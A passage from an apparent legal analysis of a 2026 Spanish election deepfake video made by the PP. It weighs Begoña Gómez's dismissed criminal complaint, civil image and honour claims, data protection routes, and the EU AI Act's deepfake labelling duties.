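**The judge found no harassment, hounding or humiliation.** The paragraph on misuse of an image therefore does not apply, because it requires the use of the image to cause one of the three. The finding also removes most of the basis for a claim of degrading treatment.

The judge held that Gómez's own part in the PSOE's campaign "excludes harassment", and that her life had not changed in any way (Pozas, 2026, *El juzgado rechaza la denuncia de Begoña Gómez contra el PP*). The second finding concerns the last element of stalking, an alteration of the victim's daily life.

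**The video was political criticism.** Barrionuevo reports that the judge considered it covered by freedom of expression. This is a justification under article 20 of the Criminal Code, which exempts a person from criminal liability for legitimately exercising a right. Stalking also requires that the person act without legitimate authority. If the judge was right, freedom of expression would protect the PP even if every other element of the offence were present.

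**The judge found that the video fitted no criminal offence.** This was her broadest finding, and the one article 269 required for refusing to admit the complaint. It would cover usurping civil status and any other offence in the complaint, although it is unclear whether she considered each one separately.

The prosecutor's position is not known. It would not have bound the judge, but a prosecutor who saw a possible crime could have appealed. Knowing the position would also show whether the referral that the PSOE wanted could have succeeded.

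### Does continued campaigning show that there was no harm?

Gómez's campaigning is relevant to the offence of stalking because it shows that she had not withdrawn from public life. The offence protects people's freedom to live as they choose, and victims often change their phone number, their route to work or even their home. When parliament created the offence in 2015, the law required a serious alteration of daily life. The 2022 reform dropped the word "serious", so a smaller change is now enough, but the victim still has to show some change.

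Gómez's campaign schedule is still weak evidence for the statement that her life had not changed in any way. She had strong reasons to carry on whatever she felt, since her husband was fighting for his job and her absence would have made news. She might have campaigned with more security, avoided interviews or dreaded every event, and her public appearances would not have shown this. A judge who refuses a complaint at the outset doesn't normally question the victim about such things.

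If staying in public life rules out a finding of harassment, a politician or activist can get protection only by leaving it. An opponent's attempt to drive someone out would then become criminal only once it had succeeded. Parliament probably did not intend this, particularly as the 2022 reform made the offence easier to prove.

The campaign has little bearing on whether an image was misused. Humiliation depends on how the video presented Gómez and what it did to her standing, and a person can be humiliated and still give a speech the next day. De Torres had a better argument, which was that the line about the chair added little to the harm because it repeated, as a joke, an accusation Gómez had faced since 2024. De Torres may have made that argument too, but the reports give most prominence to the campaign.

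Her participation does belong in the case, as part of the question of freedom of expression. Rodríguez Corchado also reports that the judge mentioned it. Because Gómez was neither a candidate nor an official, she could claim more protection than a minister. But she took an active part in the PSOE's campaign, and Sánchez said in his podcast interview that he had consulted her before bringing the election forward, according to EITB. People who help a politician campaign have to tolerate harsher criticism than people who are merely married to one. Her role therefore gave the PP more room to attack her, but it doesn't settle whether the video hurt her.

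### Does satire cover an invented confession?

The judge may have relied on political criticism rather than satire. Barrionuevo describes her ground as political criticism, while the word "satire" comes from Rodríguez Corchado's headline. The distinction matters because satire depends on the audience recognising the exaggeration, while political criticism depends mainly on whether the subject is of public interest. The chair of a prime minister's wife at a public university certainly is.

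There is a good case for protecting invented first-person speech. Comedians have long invented speech for politicians, and few people think an impersonator who plays a minister boasting about bribes should face a criminal trial. The PP's script, which is also a false confession, belongs to this tradition. Criminal punishment is also a severe measure to use against an opposition party in an election, especially when the accuser's husband leads the government.

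Viewers can see that an impersonator is somebody else, but a deepfake copies the real person's face and voice, so they have to rely on the script and any notice the video carries. In this video, the script was a fairly strong clue that the speaker wasn't really Gómez, but the notice was a weak one.

By having Gómez say in the deepfake that she owed her chair to her husband, the PP presented the claim as an admission by the one person who would know. If a party spokesman had said it instead, the PP would have been answerable for the claim, and voters could have discounted it as coming from a rival. Free expression clearly protects the opinion that she benefited from her marriage, but it is much less clear that it should protect manufactured evidence for that opinion.

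These objections probably do not justify a criminal case over Gómez's line, because the joke was recognisable, the subject was legitimate, and the accusation was old. They are stronger against the line that the PP gave to Díez. It is unclear whether de Torres, or the Central Electoral Board in its ruling, gave any weight to the obvious comedy or the AI notice. Her order does not bind other judges, but lawyers for the next party to make such a video will surely cite it.

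### Appeals and other routes

The inadmission is not an acquittal, because nobody stood trial. It means that one judge saw no crime in the facts that Gómez reported.

Gómez can ask the same judge to reconsider (*recurso de reforma*) or appeal to the Provincial Court of Madrid (*apelación*), assuming a Madrid court made the decision. Crónica Económica lists the same two options in its report on an order from the Madrid court that is investigating her. A party to a case has three days to ask for reconsideration and five to appeal. Victims who have not joined a case have twenty days to challenge a decision to close it. A court would probably apply that longer period to Gómez, because filing a complaint did not make her a party, and she would then have until late December. It is not known whether she has appealed.

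Gómez's prospects in the Provincial Court look poor. In September 2026, the court upheld the acquittal of Pilar Baselga, a commentator who had called her "Begoño", a masculine version of her name, in November 2022. The prime minister's office called the ruling "incredible" and complained that it reduced Gómez to her husband's position, according to The Objective's *La Audiencia ratifica la absolución de la tertuliana que llamó 'Begoño'* (2026). Baselga's case involved speech and no deepfake, so it does not decide this one, but it suggests that Madrid's judges are reluctant to punish even crude attacks on Gómez. The ruling also came almost four years after the remark, which suggests that a criminal case can do little about a video released during an election.

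An appeal would be most likely to succeed under the paragraph about misuse of an image. Gómez could argue that the judge looked for a change in her daily life, which that paragraph does not require, and did not properly consider whether a cloned confession is humiliating. The court might agree with her on the law but still reject the appeal because the PP neither placed an ordinary advert nor opened a fake profile.

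She could also start again with a private prosecution for calumny or insult. The time limit for both is one year, so she has until October 2027. She would first have to attempt conciliation with the PP, as Díez has already done. But a calumny case would be risky for her, because under article 207 anyone accused of calumny escapes punishment by proving that the crime they alleged took place. The PP could argue in court that she did commit influence peddling while another judge was still investigating whether she had. A civil claim over her image would not require her to prove that the PP committed any crime.

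## Could the people imitated sue over their image, voice and reputation?

Any of the six could sue the PP in the civil courts until October 2030 under a 1982 law on honour, privacy and a person's own image. A civil claim avoids several obstacles that Gómez faced in the criminal court. The claimant doesn't have to show that the video fits a listed criminal offence or prove that the PP knew a statement was false, and can sue the party itself without finding out who made the video.

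The main obstacle to suing is freedom of expression, because Spanish and European judges protect political satire broadly. Díez probably still has a reasonable case. Gómez would struggle to win a claim for harm to her reputation, but the outcome of a claim over her cloned face is harder to predict.

None of the six appears to have filed such a suit by 3 December. The only civil step to become public was Díez's request for conciliation.

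### The conciliation hearing

Civil Court No. 8 in Madrid summoned the PP to a conciliation hearing with Díez, who accuses the party of impersonating her, according to Crónica Central. El Plural's *Un juez cita al PP a un acto de conciliación* (2026) made the summons public on 17 November, twelve days before the election. It is unclear when the hearing was set for, what Díez wanted from the PP and how it ended. People who ask for conciliation over a damaging statement usually want a retraction, money or both. In her failed private prosecution, Díez had asked for the video's provisional removal and, according to an El Correo headline listed in Crónica Central's *Leire Díez se querella contra el PP por un vídeo* (2026), a Civil Guard search of the PP's headquarters.

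The summons to the party, which El Plural's headline attributes to a judge, is less significant than it sounds. A court clerk normally handles conciliation and issues the summons without assessing the merits of the claim. A court can enforce any agreement the two sides reach, and the claimant can still take legal action if they don't reach one.

Díez may have needed this step to return to the criminal courts. Under article 804 of the Criminal Procedure Act, a court cannot admit a private prosecution for calumny or insult against a private individual unless the accuser has held a conciliation hearing or tried to. She had gone to the Audiencia Nacional within two days of the video's release, which left almost no time to attempt conciliation first. The judge there turned her away, saying her filing showed an "abnormal" use of the procedure, Lillo reports. The November request therefore looks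 like preparation for a second attempt in an ordinary Madrid court.

Since April 2025, people bringing most civil claims in Spain have had to try to negotiate before suing, but claims that protect fundamental rights, including those over honour and image, are exempt. Claimants in these cases often ask for a conciliation hearing anyway, since it costs little and sometimes produces an apology.

The PP could have stayed away from the conciliation hearing. Alberto González Amador, the partner of Madrid's regional president, Isabel Díaz Ayuso of the PP, sought conciliation with Pedro Sánchez before a planned defamation prosecution and asked for €100,000. Crónica Económica reports that the court warned González Amador it would close the file if he failed to appear, but would treat conciliation as attempted if Sánchez failed to appear. González Amador also summoned María Jesús Montero, then a deputy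 prime minister, over remarks in the Senate. Nobody appeared on her behalf, and he later sued her for €40,000 for damaging his honour. The PSOE has also used the procedure, before a planned prosecution of the businessman Víctor de Aldama.

El Plural reports that Montse Mínguez had also filed a complaint, so at least three of the six people in the video took legal action. No court had ruled on her complaint by 17 November, and what has happened to it since is unclear.

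### What the 1982 law protects

The Spanish Constitution treats honour, privacy and one's own image as fundamental rights, and Organic Law 1/1982 sets out how to defend them in the civil courts (BOE, *Ley Orgánica 1/1982, de 5 de mayo*, 1982, current text). The Supreme Court held in 1989 and again in 2011 that the three rights are separate and not interchangeable, although a single act can injure more than one, as the legal study *Delimitación de la protección civil del derecho al honor* explains. A claimant who loses on reputation could therefore still win on image.

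Article 7 lists what counts as an unlawful intrusion. Three of its paragraphs matter here:

- **7.5:** capturing, reproducing or publishing a person's image by photograph, film "or any other procedure".
- **7.6:** using a person's name, voice or image for advertising, commercial or similar purposes.
- **7.7:** attributing facts to someone, or passing judgment on them, in a way that injures their dignity by harming their reputation or self-esteem.

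Express consent makes an intrusion lawful, but nobody suggests that the PP had it. The law also makes exceptions for public figures, which are the PP's best statutory argument.

A claimant who proves an intrusion doesn't have to prove harm, because article 9 presumes it. The court bases compensation for moral damage on the circumstances, the gravity of the injury and the size of the audience, so two million views would increase it. The court can also order the PP to stop using the video and, where honour is at stake, to publish the judgment at its own expense with at least the same reach as the video. Having to post a ruling in favour of Leire Díez on the accounts that carried the video would probably hurt the PP more than paying compensation.

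De Torres's refusal to open a criminal case doesn't prevent a civil claim, because conduct that is lawful under the Criminal Code can still be an unlawful intrusion under the 1982 law.

### Is election propaganda advertising?

Article 7.6 seems the most obvious basis for a deepfake claim, as the only one of the three paragraphs that mentions the voice. It applies only if the PP used Gómez's voice for advertising, commercial or similar purposes.

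A party doesn't sell anything commercially, and Spain's general advertising law defines advertising in terms of business and professional activity. Gómez's lawyers would have to rely on the words "of a similar nature". They could argue that the PP made the video to win support, distributed it as companies distribute adverts and used her likeness to attract attention. That's a fair argument, but the usual case under this paragraph is a company that uses a celebrity's face to sell a product. The PP used Gómez's face to attack her and her husband's party, and nobody would think she was endorsing the PP.

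In 2001 the Constitutional Court rejected a claim by the entertainer Emilio Aragón over an advert that alluded to one of his songs and showed a drawing of legs in the black trousers and white trainers he wore on television, but no face. The court held that the constitutional right to one's image protects a person's dignity and private sphere, while ordinary law governs the commercial value of a public image. Gómez's complaint is about dignity, so article 7.6 may be the wrong basis for her claim even if it technically applies.

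The other case is more encouraging for her. The satirical magazine *Mongolia* promoted a stage show in Cartagena with a poster that put the face of the retired bullfighter José Ortega Cano on the body of an alien. In December 2020 the Supreme Court upheld an award of €40,000 to him. It saw the poster mainly as publicity for the show and found that it contributed little to any public debate. Satire is therefore a weaker defence when it is used to sell tickets. The PP would reply that seeking votes is different from selling tickets and that corruption is clearly a matter of public interest, and it would probably win that point.

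Article 7.6 is a weak basis for a claim over Gómez's cloned voice. If election propaganda isn't similar to advertising, the 1982 law specifically protects her face and reputation but not her voice. The drafters were thinking of photographs and hidden microphones, at a time when only a few talented mimics could imitate a voice well enough to fool people.

### Is a realistic clone a caricature?

Article 7.5 fits the use of Gómez's face better. Nobody filmed her saying the line, because the PP's software generated the picture, but the article's phrase "any other procedure" is wide enough to cover a synthetic image that everyone recognises as her. It also doesn't require an advertising purpose or damage to her reputation. The European Court of Human Rights takes a similarly broad view of control over one's image. In *Reklos and Davourlis v. Greece* (2009), it ruled for the parents of a newborn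 baby whom a clinic's photographer had photographed without their consent, although the pictures were harmless. An earlier bill on AI-generated likenesses, published by the Congreso de los Diputados, cites that judgment and states that Spanish law had no rules on authorising altered images and voices.

The PP could answer with two exceptions in article 8.2, which apply only to people who hold public office or have a profession of "notoriety or public projection". The first allows publishing images of them captured at a public event or in a place open to the public, so it doesn't cover a scene that never took place. The second allows caricatures of them "in accordance with social custom".

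On a strict reading, neither exception covers a prime minister's spouse. Gómez has never held office, and running a university chair is not normally a famous profession. But a court would be unlikely to decide the case on that basis alone, because judges weigh image rights against freedom of expression even where no statutory exception applies. Since *Von Hannover v. Germany (No. 2)* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights has considered how well known the person is, how they have behaved towards the press and whether the publication contributes to a debate of general interest. Gómez is very well known and campaigned for the PSOE, and the line in the video concerned her post at a public university. She would count as a public figure on that subject, though not on her health or her children.

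Whether the video is a caricature is harder to decide. A caricature normally distorts a person's features so that the viewer sees both the likeness and the joke. The PP copied Gómez's features as faithfully as it could and exaggerated only what she said. The exception might therefore apply if caricature includes exaggerating a person's words, but not if it covers only distorting their features.

*Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007) supports the wider meaning. A Vienna gallery had shown a painting by Otto Mühl that put heads cut from newspaper photographs on painted naked bodies in sexual positions. One head was that of Walter Meischberger, a former politician of the far-right Freedom Party. The Austrian courts banned the gallery from exhibiting the work and awarded him damages. The Strasbourg court ruled by four votes to three that the ban breached freedom of expression. It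 treated the painting as caricature despite the real photographs, because nobody could take the scene for reality.

Spain's Constitutional Court has been a little stricter. In judgment 23/2010, on a photomontage, it accepted that a satirically altered photograph can have the same protection as a drawn caricature, but only if it does more than ridicule someone. The PP's video would probably pass that test because it made a political accusation.

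Social custom also favours the party more than it might seem, but it's hard to say that a custom of party headquarters publishing fake confessions existed in October 2026. Spaniards watched latex puppets of their politicians on Canal+ for years. During the campaign for the November 2019 election, a realistic deepfake called "Equipo E" put the faces of five party leaders on the cast of the old television series *The A-Team*, and people mostly laughed. But that clip didn't show the politicians admitting to anything that a judge was investigating, and no rival party had published it.

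### Reputation

Article 7.7 is much broader than the crime of calumny because it covers any damaging claim, not only accusations of crime. Courts weigh this protection against freedom of expression and treat facts and opinions differently. Someone who publishes a factual claim on a matter of public interest must have taken reasonable care to check it, but the claim need not turn out to be true. People have more freedom when they give opinions, provided they avoid insults unnecessary to the point.

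The PP's video contains two factual claims about Gómez. The first, that she confessed, is false, but the PP can argue that nobody was meant to believe it. The second is that she got her chair because of her husband. The PP can point to the open judicial investigation to defend that claim, and it didn't have to wait for a verdict before criticising her.

The Strasbourg case closest to the fake confession is probably *Nikowitz and Verlagsgruppe News v. Austria* (2007). After the Austrian skier Hermann Maier injured his leg in a road accident, the magazine *profil* published a humorous article by Rainer Nikowitz on the country's hysterical reaction. It imagined Maier's rival Stephan Eberharter hoping that Maier would slip on his crutches and break the other leg. Eberharter won a defamation case in Austria, where the courts worried that a careless reader might think he had actually said or thought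 this. The Strasbourg court ruled that Austria had breached the right to free expression, because the article was plainly satirical and an ordinary reader could see that the thoughts were made up.

Gómez's lawyers would stress that readers of *profil* had a page of ironic prose to alert them to the satire, and saw no film of Eberharter speaking. This argument is stronger when the clone is more convincing and the joke is harder to spot. But the wordplay in the PP's script makes the joke clear fairly quickly, so a court could well follow *Nikowitz*.

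Díez's position is different because the PP's line about her hiring thugs to get rid of a judge is an accusation of a specific and very serious act. A court would ask what evidence the PP had for it. Being a suspect in a criminal investigation doesn't make every accusation against her fair. Without evidence of thugs, the PP could only argue that the line was comic exaggeration.

That defence has worked before. In *Alves da Silva v. Portugal* (2009), a man drove around the town of Mortágua at carnival time with a puppet of the mayor and recorded messages hinting that the mayor took dirty money. The Portuguese courts fined him for defamation, but the European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour. However, the mayor was an elected politician, who has to tolerate more criticism than other people, and everyone in town knew it was carnival. Díez was a former party member who had never been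 elected to lead anything, and the PP is a large organisation with its own AI team.

The European Court of Human Rights has given satire less protection when the targets were ordinary people. In *Palomo Sánchez v. Spain* (2011), its Grand Chamber held by twelve votes to five that Spain had not violated the convention by allowing a company to dismiss trade unionists responsible for a newsletter with a cartoon of two employees waiting to give sexual favours to a manager. The ruling concerned dismissals rather than damages, and Díez is more of a public figure than those two employees were, but it shows that a satirical form isn't a complete defence.

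Gómez would probably lose on reputation and have perhaps an even chance on image. Díez would have a better than even chance on reputation unless the PP produced something to support the accusation. None of the Strasbourg cases involved a convincing copy of a real person's face and voice, so a Spanish judge would have some freedom to treat the clone as an aggravating factor. A judge who did so would probably award tens of thousands of euros, if Ortega Cano's case is any guide, and the decision would come years after the election.

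If Gómez lost in the Spanish courts, she could complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg that the state had failed to protect her private life. *Sousa Goucha v. Portugal* (2016) is an unpromising precedent. A comedy quiz had listed Manuel Luís Goucha, a well-known male television presenter who had recently come out as gay, among Portugal's female presenters. The Portuguese authorities refused to prosecute, and the court accepted that decision.

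### The reform that parliament never passed

The government had proposed a law that would have dealt with several of these doubts. The cabinet approved a first draft on 13 January 2026. It would restrict the use of AI-generated voices and likenesses without explicit authorisation, according to Spain in English's *Spanish government approves draft law to crack down on AI deepfakes* (2026). The text that reached parliament was a civil law to replace the 1982 law and created no new crimes, although the newspaper Ara had described the draft as a change to the Penal Code in *The Spanish government takes the first step towards making 'deepfakes' a crime* (2026).

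Several official bodies commented on the draft first. The governing council of the judiciary received it on 23 January, according to CGPJ's *Informe sobre el anteproyecto de Ley Orgánica de protección civil* (2026). The competition regulator's opinion, CNMC's *Informe sobre el anteproyecto de Ley Orgánica de protección civil* (2026), is dated 6 February. The final bill appeared on 27 July in Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica de protección civil de los derechos al honor* (2026). Congress sent it to its Constitutional Committee and gave members until 17 September to propose amendments.

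According to its explanatory memorandum, the bill would create a new kind of unlawful intrusion, which covers spreading or using a person's image or voice that has been created, simulated or manipulated with technology to seem "extremely realistic". This is broader than the AI Act's definition of a deepfake because the technology doesn't have to be AI. The bill would also protect the voice without requiring proof of an advertising purpose, which would close the gap in article 7.6.

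The exception for satire had three conditions. The person imitated had to hold public office or work in a publicly prominent profession. The imitation had to be part of a clearly creative, satirical, artistic or fictional work or programme, or something similar. Whoever published it had to disclose the artificial content in a suitable way that didn't spoil the work. According to the memorandum, the government took this exception from the AI Act.

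The PP's video would have had mixed prospects under these rules. The faces and voices were realistic enough to count as an intrusion, so the party would have needed the exception. The punchlines make the video manifestly satirical, although a lawyer could dispute whether a campaign clip is a "work or programme". The PP's weakest point would have been its small, faint notice, since a larger one would have done little to spoil the humour.

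Gómez would have had another argument, because the bill kept the old wording about public office and prominent professions. Read literally, that wording would allow a labelled satirical deepfake of a minister but forbid the same deepfake of the minister's husband or wife. The distinction may be sensible, but the memorandum doesn't explain it, and courts would probably have applied it less strictly to a spouse who campaigns.

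Two other changes in the bill would have helped all six. It prohibited purely symbolic compensation for moral damage. It also amended the Civil Procedure Act to state explicitly that a judge could order the removal of real, manipulated or simulated images and voices as an interim measure. Judges can already order interim measures under the 1982 law, but the explicit power would have made an urgent request in late October easier to argue. A judge might still have refused to order the removal of a party's message during an election.

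The bill lapsed when parliament was dissolved, as unfinished bills do under the standing orders of Congress. Spanish elections take place 54 days after the decree that calls them, so the dissolution must have come on about 6 October, less than three weeks after the deadline for amendments. The PP posted its video about two weeks later, when the 1982 law still applied. A new government could reintroduce the bill, but it could not apply it to a video from 2026, and the PP has little reason to hurry.

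### Data protection

A recognisable face or voice is personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and anyone who uses it needs a legal basis. The Spanish Data Protection Agency (AEPD) held in a 2025 sanctions case that synthetic images can also be personal data. The exemption for private household activity doesn't cover a political party. Each of the six people imitated could complain to the AEPD free of charge, without a lawyer.

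The PP had no consent, so it would probably claim a legitimate interest in political communication. The six could reply that their own interests outweigh the party's and that the invented confessions breach the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. But an invented line in a satire isn't inaccurate in quite the same way as a wrong entry in a credit file. The right to have data erased also doesn't apply where keeping them online is necessary for freedom of expression. The AEPD would weigh much the same considerations as a civil court, but it has less experience of satire.

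Data protection law has some practical advantages. The agency can investigate on its own initiative, order a party to stop using the data while a case is open, and impose fines of up to €20 million, far more than the Central Electoral Board can. A person who has suffered damage can separately claim compensation in court. But the procedure isn't fast, as the agency has three months just to decide whether to admit a complaint.

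The bill on honour and image did not change the data protection route. In its legal opinion on the draft, AEPD (2026) called data protection a fundamental right closely connected with honour, privacy and image, which the Constitution places in the same article. A claimant could rely on both data protection law and the law on honour and image.

All the complaints that became public went to the courts or the electoral board. It is unclear whether anyone also complained to the AEPD. At least one of the six probably considered doing so, because a complaint about the cloned voice doesn't depend on whether election propaganda counts as advertising.

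## Did the EU AI Act require the video to be labelled?

The EU AI Act almost certainly required the PP to label the video. Since 2 August 2026, article 50(4) of the Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has required anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. The PP posted its video 80 days after that date. The same article has a lighter rule for satire, but still requires disclosure.

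The PP put a notice on the video, but it probably didn't meet Article 50(5), which requires the notice to be clear and distinguishable. The lettering was small and semi-transparent, and ran along the bottom of the picture. A regulator could reasonably disagree, and none is known to have ruled.

The Act does not ban political deepfakes. Under this law, a party may show an opponent saying things they never said, as long as it tells viewers that AI produced the recording.

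### When the duty began

Under Article 113, the Act applies from 2 August 2026, except for listed parts that start earlier or later. Article 50 is not one of those exceptions, so it applies from that date. The Act is an EU regulation, so it applies in Spain without a Spanish law to bring it into effect.

The EU amended the AI Act's timetable through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament adopted it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and was to enter into force three days later, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). That was less than a week before article 50 began to apply. A campaign team that had read only that the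 EU was delaying parts of the AI Act might have thought that labelling could wait too.

It could not, because the delay applied only to providers, the companies that make AI systems. Article 50(2) requires them to add a machine-readable mark, such as a hidden watermark, that identifies the output as artificial. The Omnibus gave them until 2 December 2026 to comply for systems already on the market before 2 August. Article 50(4) covers deployers, the people and organisations that use the systems, and requires a disclosure that viewers can perceive. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that this duty applied from 2 August "without deferral". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published three months before the video, likewise limit the extra time to article 50(2).

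Another Commission page, the questions and answers accompanying the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, is less precise. It mentions the duties of providers and deployers together, then describes an exception for older AI systems until 2 December. A web page cannot extend a grace period beyond what the regulation grants, though a lawyer for the PP could still quote the passage.

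The different dates matter if the PP used a tool that was on the market before August. In that case, the video could lawfully have lacked a hidden watermark until three days after the election, and a visible notice might have been the only sign of AI that the law guaranteed to voters. It is not known which tool the party used.

The date of production could also matter. The European Commission says that deepfakes made before 2 August 2026 do not need to be labelled retroactively. It says that AI-written text published after that date needs a label even if it was written earlier, but it does not say the same about deepfakes. Read literally, this would let a party make deepfakes in July and release them without labels in October. There is no sign that the PP did so. Its video responded to a Socialist campaign and appeared about two weeks after the election was called, so the party most likely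 made it in the autumn.

Information about the duty was also available in Spain. On 11 September, the public broadcaster RTVE published an explainer, *Reglamento sobre IA de la UE* (2026), on who must disclose their use of AI and when.

### Whether the video was a deepfake

Article 3(60) defines a deepfake as content that is made or altered with AI, resembles someone or something real, and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The video meets the first two conditions because the PP used AI and the imitations closely resemble six real people.

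The PP would contest the last condition. Sémper claimed that everyone could see what the party was doing, which in legal terms is an argument that the video did not falsely appear authentic and so was not a deepfake.

The European Commission's interpretation of the condition makes this argument difficult. The test is objective, so it doesn't matter whether the PP meant to deceive anyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig drew the same conclusion from the Commission's draft in May. The deployer also has to consider everyone it can reasonably expect to see the video, including children, older people and people who know little about AI, rather than just an average viewer. If the video would mislead those groups, that may be enough to make it a deepfake.

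The PP posted the video publicly on three large platforms, so it had to expect almost any kind of viewer. Many people would have come across it while scrolling on a phone. Somebody who watched Gómez for only three seconds would not have heard enough confessions to notice that they all had the same punchline. The pun may have added to the confusion, because a viewer who remembered the earlier Socialist campaign could briefly have mistaken the clip for part of it.

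The PP's best argument is that its audience wouldn't have expected the video to be authentic. The Commission accepts that artificial content may fall outside the definition in such cases, and mentions special effects in films. Anyone who watched the whole video on the PP's account had good reason to doubt it. But the comparison with films is weak, because parties' accounts also carry genuine clips of politicians speaking.

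Article 50's special rule for evidently satirical deepfakes also weakens the PP's position, because the rule would have almost nothing to apply to if obvious humour took a video outside the definition of a deepfake. The European Commission gives the example of an altered image of a real politician in a scene that mocks his decisions, which it treats as a satirical deepfake even though the joke is clear. Its examples of content that is not a deepfake are much further from reality, such as a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower or mice arguing about cheese.

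The PP's notice cannot take the video outside the definition of a deepfake either. If a notice stopped a video from appearing authentic, a labelled deepfake would no longer be a deepfake, and the duty to label it would disappear. It makes more sense to apply the definition to the video as it would look without the notice.

The words "or truthful" may widen the definition. The Commission explains that authenticity concerns how a recording was made, while truthfulness concerns whether its content is correct. A viewer might realise that AI produced Díez's voice but still believe the scene re-enacted something she had really admitted. How far a court would accept this reading is uncertain, because almost any misleading political message made with AI could then count as a deepfake.

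There is perhaps a nine in ten chance that the video met the Act's definition of a deepfake. Some doubt remains because the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a final interpretation.

### Whether the PP was the deployer

Under article 3(4), a deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. Campaigning by a national party plainly falls outside that exception, so the remaining issue is who used the AI.

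The available evidence suggests that the PP was the deployer of the AI system used to make the video. Cruz Martín says the party created the video with AI, and the PP had set up an AI team at its headquarters by March 2025. According to the European Commission, staff who operated the software on the party's instructions would not be deployers themselves, because the organisation that employs them is responsible.

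The answer would be less obvious if an outside agency had made the video. But the PP would still be a deployer if it had asked the agency for a clip in which AI copies of six Socialists confess, then approved the script and the final cut. The Commission looks at who takes responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it is used, which doesn't require technical control. The party would also remain a deployer if it hired contractors or freelancers who worked under its responsibility and control.

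If the PP asked only for a funny clip about Socialist corruption and left the method to the agency, the agency would have to make the disclosure. The Commission says that a company that commissions an advertisement without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. The agency should also take proportionate steps to make sure that viewers see the disclosure, for example by putting a condition in its contract with whoever distributes the video.

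People who only pass on someone else's deepfake are not deployers, which may leave a loophole. A party that received a properly labelled video and then shrank the label might claim that it wasn't bound by article 50(4). A regulator could answer that altering the label amounts to taking control of how the output is used, but the guidelines don't settle the point.

The PP would find it hard to use this defence. Sémper said openly that the party was using digital tools to expose the Socialists, and the video depended on imitating real people. The party is unlikely to have approved it without deciding to use AI. The chance that the PP counts as a deployer is also about nine in ten.

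### What the satire rule changes

Article 50(4) relaxes the disclosure rule for deepfakes in works or programmes that are "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or similar. The deployer must still disclose that the work contains AI-generated or manipulated content, but may do so in a way that suits the work and doesn't spoil it for the audience. A comedian, for example, doesn't have to cover the picture with a warning.

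A campaign clip can count as a work. The European Commission does not tie the term to copyright protection, and it describes satirical works as using humour to criticise society, politics, business or public figures. The PP's video fits this description well because it attacks a governing party with a repeated pun and exaggerated confessions.

The word "evidently" is more of an obstacle. The Commission interprets it strictly because the rule gives a weaker warning to the people who might be deceived. Content doesn't qualify if its nature is unclear to its audience. Relevant factors include its style, where it appears and what the audience expects.

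The video's style favours the PP, but where it was published does not, because viewers don't go to a party's official account for comedy as they do to a satirical programme. People expect parties to mock each other before an election, but also to make accusations that they want voters to believe, so viewers' expectations support both sides.

The Commission says that when a deepfake is both informative and creative, its informative character prevails and the ordinary labelling rule applies. The PP's defence that its video exposes how the Socialists really behave could therefore hurt it, because it makes the video sound more like information. But nearly all political satire claims to reveal something true about its target, so a strict reading would leave very little of it under the lighter rule, which can't be what the EU's legislators intended.

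The video probably qualifies as evidently satirical, but only narrowly. The rule applies to a work as a whole, so it would most likely apply equally to all six confessions, including Díez's line about thugs.

Winning this argument would give the PP only limited help. The lighter rule gives a deployer more freedom over where and how it places the notice, but the Commission says that article 50(5) still applies, so the notice must be clear, distinguishable and on time.

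### What makes a notice clear

Article 50(5) requires the deployer to inform viewers "in a clear and distinguishable manner", no later than their first exposure to the content. The notice must also meet any accessibility requirements that apply.

The European Commission considers a notice clear if it is noticeable, accessible and easy to understand, and distinguishable if it stands apart from the information around it. A notice fails if people can easily miss it under normal viewing conditions. First exposure means the first time each person encounters the video, so a warning shown only to early viewers does not cover people who find the clip later. The natural place for the notice in an ordinary video is at the start, and the deployer should repeat it where possible if people are likely to join later.

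The code of practice turns these principles into more detailed instructions. Six independent experts led the drafting, which involved more than 187 participants, and the code appeared on 10 June 2026. Organisations can choose whether to sign it, and the European Commission says that it adds no duties to those in the Act. For an ordinary deepfake video, signatories agree to the following:

- The label has the letters "AI" as its main visual element, although its size and style may vary if people can still read and recognise it. There is an optional EU icon.
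- It sits directly on the video, or appears to, in a place that nothing else covers. The code suggests the top right corner.
- Viewers can recognise it immediately, without clicking on anything or looking closely.
- It appears at the beginning and, where possible, at regular intervals. The code encourages signatories to keep it on screen throughout but doesn't oblige them to.

For evidently satirical work, the label may instead appear next to the video or in its description. It must still be visible without any extra step, and for long enough that people can easily notice it.

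The code sets no minimum size for the label, either in millimetres or as a share of the screen. This is understandable, since the same video may appear on a phone and on a billboard, but it leaves plenty of room for argument about whether small lettering is enough.

Neither the PP nor the PSOE had signed the code by 18 November, when the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories, including the energy company Iberdrola and Barcelona's provincial council. A party that hasn't signed can comply with the Act in other ways, but the Commission expects it to be able to explain them, for example by comparing its measures with those in the code. The code's instructions would therefore be a natural starting point for judging the PP's notice.

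### Four versions of the same clip

The table covers four hypothetical releases of the PP's 45-second video, identical except for the kind of notice. In each case, the video is assumed to be a deepfake and the PP its deployer.

| Version | Under the ordinary rule | If the video is evidently satirical |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | Breach | Breach |
| A notice only in the text of the post | Probably a breach | Possibly enough, if everyone sees it without clicking |
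| A brief caption at the end | Breach | Almost certainly a breach |
| A readable caption throughout | Complies | Complies |

With no notice, the PP's only defences would be that the video was not a deepfake or that somebody else was the deployer. The party's name on the account wouldn't help, because it doesn't show how the video was made. A hidden watermark wouldn't help either. The European Commission says deployers can't rely on the provider's machine-readable mark, since people can't see it. The PP also couldn't argue that a person had checked the video before publication, because the exception for human review covers only text.

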